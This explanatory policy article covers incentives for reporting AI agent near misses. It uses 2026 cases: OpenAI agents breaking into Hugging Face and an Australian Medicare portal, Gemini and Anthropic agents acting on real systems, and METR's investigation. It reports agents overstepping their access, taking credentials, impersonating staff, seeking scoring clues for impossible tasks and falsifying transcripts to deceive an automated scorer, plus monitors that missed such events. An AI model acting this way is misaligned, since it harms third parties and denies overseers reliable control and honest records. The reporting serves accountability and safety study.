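# Incentives for companies that deploy AI agents to report near misses

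## What an agent near miss is and why a company might not report it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It is built around a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Other software lets the model use tools, for example to query a database, send an email, run code or pay an invoice. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent assigned to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices may read the accounts, write to suppliers, correct entries and set up payments before anybody looks at its work.

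Because AI agents act, their errors can cost money, destroy data or reach strangers' computers, though they often stop short of that. An agent near miss is an event in which an agent almost caused harm or almost escaped the limits its operator had set. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long collected reports of near misses, which are much more common than accidents and can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The companies that hold this information about AI agents have little obvious reason to report it. The main possible incentives are public credit, reputation and legal protection, but whether any of them works is an open question.

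### Deployers and developers

A developer trains the model on which an agent runs. A deployer runs the agent in its own work or offers it to customers, whether or not it built the model. Suppose a freight company buys a bookkeeping agent from a software firm, and the software firm built the agent on a model from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic is the developer, while the freight company and the software firm are both deployers. (Anthropic is a deployer too whenever its own staff use agents to write code.)

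The two kinds of company know different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, treats agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, access to tools and delegated authority. The deployer grants the credentials and decides which actions need a human's approval. Deployers will probably also hear of problems first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

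NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, still lists as future work how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users after an agent goes wrong. Most of what the public knows about agents breaking their limits comes from developers who were training or testing models at the time, and it may not apply to a company that deploys agents, such as a freight company.

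### What counts as a near miss

In October 2026, the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published official definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of a task or keep humans in charge of it. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies class the action as instructed. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

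The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their ten practices, which include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, are voluntary and "may also apply" to deployers.

Wei and Heim start from harm instead of control, and arrange events in a sequence:

- A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A bookkeeping agent with the power to pay any account, still in a test environment, is a hazard.
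- A situation is a hazard in a setting where it can do damage. The same agent connected to a live bank account is a situation.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control. The agent sets up a payment to the wrong supplier and the bank rejects it.
- A harm event is one in which the damage happens. The money leaves.

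Hazards and situations are conditions that testers can look for before anything goes wrong. Near misses and harm events appear only once a system is running among real accounts and real people, so the deployer of a commercial agent is usually the one who can see them.

Three invented events show how far the two approaches agree.

In the first case, an agent drafts a payment of $90,000 for a $9,000 invoice, and a clerk who must approve every payment stops it. This is clearly a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition, but it probably falls outside the federal ones. The operator told the agent to draft payments and it did, so a payment of the wrong size would have been a costly mistake but not a breach of control. If the agent had instead tried to pay somebody outside the approved list of suppliers, the clerk would have prevented an unauthorised transaction, which the agencies give as an example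 of what a control incident can involve.

In the second case, an agent tries to open a folder that its permissions exclude, gets an error message and goes back to its task. Nobody told it to open the folder, and weaker access controls would have let it in, so this looks like a control near miss. Whether it is also a harm near miss depends on what was in the folder. An agent may be blocked like this dozens of times a day for innocent reasons, and a company that reported every instance would overwhelm whoever received the reports. The company therefore has to use the terms "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" to choose which events to report, and it decides what those terms mean.

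In the third, an agent deletes a customer database against instructions and engineers restore it from backup that evening. It is tempting to call this a near miss, since the data came back. Under the federal definition it is a control incident, because the agent took a significant action that nobody instructed and the operator's limits failed. The backup limited the damage afterwards. In the harm sequence it would count as a harm event if customers lost a day's work, and perhaps as a near miss if nobody noticed. (The event is not far-fetched. Kumar and colleagues record a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes.)

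In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that the outcome was harmless only because the maintainer refused. This incident, too, was a near miss in terms of harm, although the limits on the agents had already failed.

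A workable definition of a near miss is an event that could have led to harm or to a control incident but did not. If an agent did break its limits in a significant way, the event is a control incident, even if nobody was hurt. Companies have a reason to prefer the milder term "near miss" in their disclosures.

### Where reports get lost

An event goes through several steps before it is reported outside the company. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which drew on interviews with more than 100 people at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical plants, divided the process into seven stages so that a plant could find its weakest stage. For agents, four steps are enough: somebody or something detects the event, a person recognises it as a near miss, that person tells managers, and the managers tell outsiders. If half of the remaining events dropped out at each step,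 about 6 in 100 would be reported outside the company.

Near misses are hard to detect because agents produce more records than people can read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said the leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is so much data. Researchers at those companies think hundreds or even thousands of further escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. In the examples that Lemieux and Abouzeid collect, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-equipped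 AI companies in the world, so a typical deployer presumably detects less, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The records needed to explain a near miss may also be incomplete or already deleted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's failure unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and changes to its stored memory, so one input and one output will not explain it. European law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls or memory changes, and the six months may run out before anyone realises that something went wrong.

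People often fail to recognize a near miss because they tend to see it as a success. The abstract of *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a talk to chemical engineers, describes experiments and other empirical work in which a near miss led people to conclude that they had overestimated the danger, and then to take more risk. The clerk who catches the $90,000 payment may well decide that the approval step works and the agent is fine.

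Employees may have their own reasons not to tell managers about a near miss. According to the research that Wei and Heim review, a primary reason people stay silent is fear of being identified and then punished, and this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous. Some warnings go no further than the people who first see them. Lemieux and Abouzeid's list of failures at OpenAI includes signals from late May 2026 that staff did not escalate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a reporting channel that takes little effort to use and protection for employees who pass bad news upward.

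The company makes the final decision about whether to report a near miss, so having content, well-protected employees does not guarantee a report. An Australian government paper, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), attributes the shortage of public data on agent failures to concern for reputation and expects the shortage to continue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, says "no amount of cajoling" by insurers or voluntary schemes is likely to make developers share near misses that could hurt their reputations. Both papers offer informed judgments without measurements to support them.

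The public record offers some indirect evidence that agent near misses go unreported. Of the 92 failures in the registry of Kumar and colleagues that involved no attacker, 87 caused real harm. Incidents reported inside organisations can show the opposite pattern. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The comparison cannot establish how many agent near misses companies have kept to themselves, since Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry is a selected set of disclosures and cannot support failure rates. But if agent incidents resemble hospital incidents even roughly, most of them cause no harm, and the public record leaves most of those harmless incidents out.

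### Credit, reputation and safe harbours

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that catalogues built from news stories come too late to prevent anything, and that developers, designers and deployers should have incentives to share near misses. Shrishak's model was aviation's approach to reporting, which is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Wei and Heim are less sure that this approach would work for AI, because AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing and general-purpose AI is used in many industries at once.

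Such proposals often offer three incentives. Credit is recognition without money, such as a named acknowledgement or an award. Reputation is the standing a company expects to gain if others see it report, or to lose if they catch it staying silent. A safe harbour is a rule that removes or reduces legal consequences for those who report under set conditions.

An incentive can work on a person or on a company, and the two are easy to confuse. An award for the clerk who caught the payment may encourage the clerk to tell a manager, but it gives the freight company no reason to tell anyone else. Likewise, a promise not to discipline employees doesn't protect the company from a customer who reads the report and cancels a contract.

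### When reporting pays

A simple rule shows what the company-level inducements have to overcome. A company that cares only about its own costs reports a near miss when

c + R − b < q × S

The left side is the net cost of reporting. The term c is the cost of preparing the report, including engineers' time reconstructing what the agent did. R is the loss the company expects after reporting, from penalties, lawsuits, lost customers or confidential data that leaks with the report. The private benefit b covers credit, goodwill and any help the recipient offers. The right side is the expected cost of silence, where q is the chance that outsiders find out anyway and S is the loss if they do. Economists have developed fuller versions of this comparison for companies that report their own offences.

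In a hypothetical case, a company would spend $20,000 preparing a report, expect to lose $200,000 after reporting and gain a private benefit of $10,000, so reporting would have a net expected cost of $210,000. If it didn't report, it would face a 5% chance of the near miss being discovered, which would cost $2 million, so the expected cost would be $100,000. The company therefore doesn't report.

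| Case | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $210,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| Safe harbour cuts R to $60,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | Report |
| Chance of discovery rises to 15% | $210,000 | $300,000 | Report |
| Credit raises b to $120,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Tie |
| Safe harbour as above, chance of discovery 1% | $70,000 | $20,000 | Silence |

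A safe harbour that cuts R to $60,000 reverses the decision. R does not fall to zero because customers may still leave even if the law waives the fine. Raising the chance of discovery to 15% also reverses the decision, even without leniency. Credit alone would reverse it only if it were worth more than $120,000 to the company, twelve times the benefit in the starting figures. An acknowledgement on a web page is probably not worth that much to a freight company, though a large developer that markets itself on safety might value it more.

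Reputation affects three terms in the rule, so its overall effect is hard to predict. If people admire a company for being candid, b rises. If a report makes customers nervous, R rises, and if a cover-up angers the public, S rises. Telling companies that their reputation is at stake could therefore make them more or less likely to report.

Near misses probably have a very low chance of discovery, as in the last row of the table. A harmed customer can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but a near miss has no victim, so nobody outside the company has a loss to explain. The evidence is in the company's own logs, and Lemieux and Abouzeid observe of agent incidents generally that the organisation that runs the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. At a 1% chance of discovery, the same safe harbour is no longer enough. With the other figures unchanged, it would have to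 bring R below $10,000.

People outside a company can sometimes learn of a near miss it hasn't reported. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was an outsider and could have told anyone. Employees also leave and talk. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used traces that agents had left in public places to show that the earliest known activity was in March 2026, not May, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount. But these discoveries all depend on an agent interacting with something outside the company or on a person disclosing what happened inside it, and a wrong payment that a clerk stops before it is sent involves neither.

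The rule treats each event separately, although one leak may expose a series of unreported events. It also assumes that managers know their own q and S, which they surely do not. Finally, it leaves out the benefit to other companies, which could fix the same weakness in their own agents if they heard about it. That benefit is the main reason for wanting near-miss reports, but the company deciding whether to file one gets almost none of it.

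## AI agent incidents disclosed in 2026 and what followed for the companies

Between July and November 2026, several AI companies acknowledged that their agents had entered third parties' computer systems or sent false material to real websites. Most of these events were control incidents, not near misses, and nearly all happened during model training or testing. The public now knows roughly when each company learned of a problem, when it told anyone and what happened next, but knows much less about near misses at ordinary deployers.

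### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Starting on 10 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

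OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July the company notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted its part. That disclosure was fast, but OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that weeks earlier, in late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages.

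The late-May activity apparently harmed nobody outside OpenAI. It was probably already a control incident, because the agents had got past limits on their access, but it was also the kind of warning that near-miss reporting is meant to spread. The warning got lost inside the company before the question of telling outsiders came up.

By the time OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, the victim, Hugging Face, had already published an account of the incident and gone to the police. Investigators might well have traced the agents back to OpenAI, so the chance of discovery (q in the rule above) was already high. The admission therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

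### OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal

In OpenAI's next case, unlike the previous one, the victim had not noticed the break-in. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took files that were not public.

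Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing.

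Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed it at a press conference in New York around 23 September. He complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

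OpenAI apologised on 28 September and named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed without permission. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. OpenAI told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, around the time Albanese spoke.

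Agents tried to get past the institute's access controls, but the material they downloaded appears to have been public. This event is the closest of the four to a near miss, and OpenAI took two weeks longer to report it than the Medicare break-in. The company may have put the serious cases first or needed more time to work out what had happened. Either way, the institute had to wait to learn about a weakness that a more successful agent could have used.

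The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Stanciuc's account of 29 September, the agent took login credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an agency relying on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

### Google's Gemini and three companies

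In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The exercise featured a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* found out about them. A Google executive said the company had contacted those affected but, in Sabin's account, did not say when. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google told the public only when the newspaper asked for comment.

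OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had by then acknowledged similar events, and Sabin described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not. Disclosures by competitors can make a company's silence more conspicuous, but Google still said nothing in the seven weeks or so before a journalist called.

### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

Anthropic volunteered more information than the other developers about incidents of little consequence. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around data restrictions or ran commands on servers that belonged to others. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world effect. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and said it had briefed the White House and notified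 each government agency involved.

In one episode, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In terms of harm, this was a near miss, but the model had clearly left the setting its operators intended.

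The other episode upset people more. On 18 July an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It opened a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as responding that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

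Part of Anthropic's report covers its internal use of Claude, which makes the company a deployer as well as a developer. But a company that trains the model it deploys has unusual access to records of what its agents did, and Anthropic markets itself on safety. Its willingness to publish small failures is therefore weak evidence that a freight company would do the same.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

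On 13 November, two small organisations published accounts that may be the nearest thing to a joint near-miss report. They were Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Neely (2026) summarises both accounts in a personal essay, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

In October, Trajectory gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch's live website, tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. According to Neely, nobody was harmed. Trajectory said its own failures included a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before tests, monitor them actively and report fully afterwards.

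Neely credits the openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. This is Neely's inference, and either organisation may have reasoned differently. But it fits the rule, because if the other side is going to talk, q is close to 100% and an organisation gains nothing by staying silent. Neely also concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open.

### How long it took

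| Episode (2026) | Event | Company knew | Company told those affected | Public learned | First to go public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 21 July (Hugging Face had already found the break-in) | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
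| Google, three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | No date given | No date given | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | October | No date given | No date given | 13 November | Both together |

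A single figure for a company's delay in reporting can mislead, because it can combine time when the company did not know about the incident with time when it knew but had not reported it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic was unaware of the tip for about ten weeks, then took perhaps a week or two to report it. OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare break-in for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before emailing the agency. Google knew of its three cases for about seven weeks before confirming them publicly.

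Credit or a safe harbour for reporting could shorten only the time between a company learning of an incident and reporting it. Such incentives might reduce delays like OpenAI's 29 days and Google's seven weeks. Better monitoring would have helped the police in Philadelphia more than either incentive.

In most of these incidents, someone outside the company already knew what had happened or could have found out from records they held. Hugging Face had its server logs, Irregular knew about Gemini, and the State Department had 20 odd applications. The table includes no errors that someone inside the company caught before they had an effect outside it, such as a wrong payment that a clerk stops before it is sent.

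### What the companies got for speaking

The disclosures drew some praise. OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who was "grateful for the collaboration". But Hugging Face was still working with OpenAI on the clean-up, and OpenAI had just given it access to restricted cybersecurity tools. Neely, who had no evident stake, called the Trajectory and Epoch accounts the most useful AI safety documents of the month. Nothing here suggests that a company won customers or investors by being open.

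Disclosure also led to demands for more information. A week after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune (2026) described "significant pressure" on the company from security researchers and executives to publish a fuller account. OpenAI issued further details on 28 July, including that its agents had used accounts on four other services, and published a full technical report on 26 August. It also let METR and other outsiders investigate. For a company deciding whether to report, the cost of preparing a report (c in the rule) therefore includes the cost of the later reports that the first one makes necessary.

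OpenAI would have faced some of the disruption even if nobody outside the company had heard of the Hugging Face break-in. It restricted access to the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and rebuilt parts of its research systems. The break-in itself made these steps necessary, so a company would be mistaken to count them as consequences of disclosure.

California's lawsuit was also mostly a consequence of the incident itself rather than of its disclosure. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models. Still, Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time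 may be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI had admitted in August that some of its staff saw warning signs in May, and a lawyer advising another company in that position would notice that.

Criminal liability looks like a smaller risk. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, a requirement that is hard to apply when an agent acted by itself.

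In Australia, the delay in warning hurt OpenAI separately from the breach itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised both for what the models did and for how the company responded. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, faced lawmakers on 6 October and conceded that OpenAI had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The company promised a taskforce of local experts to propose better reporting rules, and offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cybersecurity fund. An earlier warning would not have prevented the government's review of the breach or the push for an AI safety law in 2027, but OpenAI might not have had to apologise for its response.

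Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began looking into the matter. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had published long accounts of their agents' break-ins. A regulator would want to examine the break-ins themselves, so the planned investigations do not show that the Commission is punishing the companies for publishing. Executives at other companies may still believe that it is, and that belief would affect their next decision about disclosure.

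In response to Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all developers to report such incidents at once and repair any damage without delay, as Hoefer recounts. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day, though they must have been drafting them for some time. None of this created a legal duty, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no clear requirement in federal law to report such events.

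These few cases are consistent with companies being punished for honesty or for delay, but cannot prove either. They also cannot show that what happened to OpenAI or Anthropic deterred other companies. The events differed greatly in severity. OpenAI had the worst break-in and also published some of the fullest reports, so the effects of the break-in cannot be separated from those of the reports. The comparison also leaves out any company that kept an incident quiet and was not found out.

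### Incidents found only in old records

Some incidents went unreported before July because the companies involved did not know about them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins and announced them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which showed a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

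Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This suggests that there were no other comparable break-ins, provided that Claude can reliably judge its own transcripts. The search didn't count near misses, because its threshold was the severity of the four known cases. The visa applications from May, which Anthropic considers much less serious, became public a month later.

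At least eight episodes, counting the four Australian websites that OpenAI found in its own review, came to light only because two companies went back through old records. Before then, nobody at either company appears to have been considering whether to report them.

This matters for the rule in the previous section, which assumes that a company knows about its near miss. Searching half a billion transcripts costs money, and what a company finds may bring lawsuits and hearings. A company that expects more trouble than benefit from knowing can choose not to look, and then it has nothing to hide. An incentive that only rewards companies for reporting events they know about leaves that option open. OpenAI began reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have changed its calculation.

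### Companies that only use agents

Two of the organisations that reported incidents were technically deployers. Trajectory Labs was running agents in its own work, as was the UK AI Security Institute, whose July tests included the attempt to slip malicious code into a software project. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. But both organisations test AI, and publishing what goes wrong is close to being their product. An evaluator that hid its failures would have little to offer, so it has a reason to report them that a bank or a retailer lacks.

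People outside the companies disclosed the best-known cases at commercial software companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor and Replit customer, publicised the deletion of his database on Replit in posts on X in July 2025. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then apologised and promised changes. Replit could not realistically have kept the deletion quiet, because the database belonged to a customer.

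In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in an outage at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and not to AI. Kumar and colleagues count credentials and delegated authority as parts of an agent system, so under their approach excessive permissions would be a reason to record the event as an agent failure. Amazon's answer shows how a deployer can accept most of the facts about an event and still keep it from being counted as an agent failure.

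Neither company was the first to disclose its incident, but two famous cases cannot show how often deployers report. Both involved real disruption and a witness who was willing to talk. Near misses that a bank or retailer reported privately to a regulator or the agent's vendor would leave no public trace.

Broader surveys of AI failures suggest that they are underreported, though none isolates near misses. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users of AI systems both report too little.

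Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, so their filings with the US securities regulator are another place to look for AI incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, most of which are presumably users of AI and not developers. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or lacked detail about how the company was reducing the risk. Specific events appear much less often. A study that matched 307 AI incidents to the filings of 21 companies found that the filings specifically identified only four of them, or about 1.3%.

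The companies did not necessarily hide the other 303. They have to disclose what would matter to an investor, and most AI incidents are too small to affect a large company's share price. A near miss, which by definition causes little or no loss, is even less likely to be disclosed. Securities law may push companies to write about AI risk in general, but it gives them little reason to describe a specific near miss, such as an agent almost paying the wrong supplier.

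Developers cannot make up for reports that their customers don't file. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that when a model's weights are public, anybody can run it on their own computers, and its developer may never learn what went wrong. They argue that incident reporting should therefore cover every company in the chain between the developer and the final user, and that somebody should build infrastructure that makes reports easy to file. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business operations.

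## What it takes to check a report: the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After a company reports an incident, someone may need to check whether the report is true and complete. This takes money, time and access. If it takes too much, whoever receives the reports has to take companies at their word, and a company can then earn credit or legal protection with a report that leaves out the worst part of the incident.

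The most detailed public attempt to check an AI company's account of its own agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The case shows what checking a report involves, but it is a poor guide to what checking would cost at a freight company, because OpenAI is a developer with an enormous volume of records and had a serious break-in to explain.

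### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It agreed terms with METR on 29 July, eight days after admitting its part in the break-in. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

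Three investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators worked mainly from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from transcripts that each contained one agent's actions and written reasoning.

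The original plan was a single visit of two days, which would have produced a much weaker report.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts held a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |

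METR discovered the gap in the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much fuller set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and an honest company can easily hand over an incomplete record that way. There is no sign that it was hiding the missing transcripts.

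Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of this analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a deceptive act against Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR still considers that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

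### What the outsiders added and what they could not examine

OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. METR added that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

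OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents were probably looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were trying to find another way to pass. This difference matters for prevention because locking away the solutions would not have fixed the impossible tasks.

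The third finding was that agents had falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their records and were testing ways to deceive it. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it acknowledged that it might have missed better ones.

The agreed scope excluded several questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the planned fixes were adequate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. For near-miss reporting, the most serious omission was probably the late-May activity that OpenAI's staff had noticed but not escalated. It fell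 outside the scope because it happened before the start date.

Much of the evidence from the first days of the agreed period no longer existed. On 6 July, while dealing with a related security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that hosted an earlier message board. This was a sensible repair, but it erased the board's messages, which had recorded the warning signs. METR saw one transcript from before 6 July and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

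OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, readers argued that a report edited on those terms was not independent, since METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Investigators who rely on companies to volunteer also have a reason to be lenient with those that do. METR stands by its findings, but says that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing.

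### The parts of the cost

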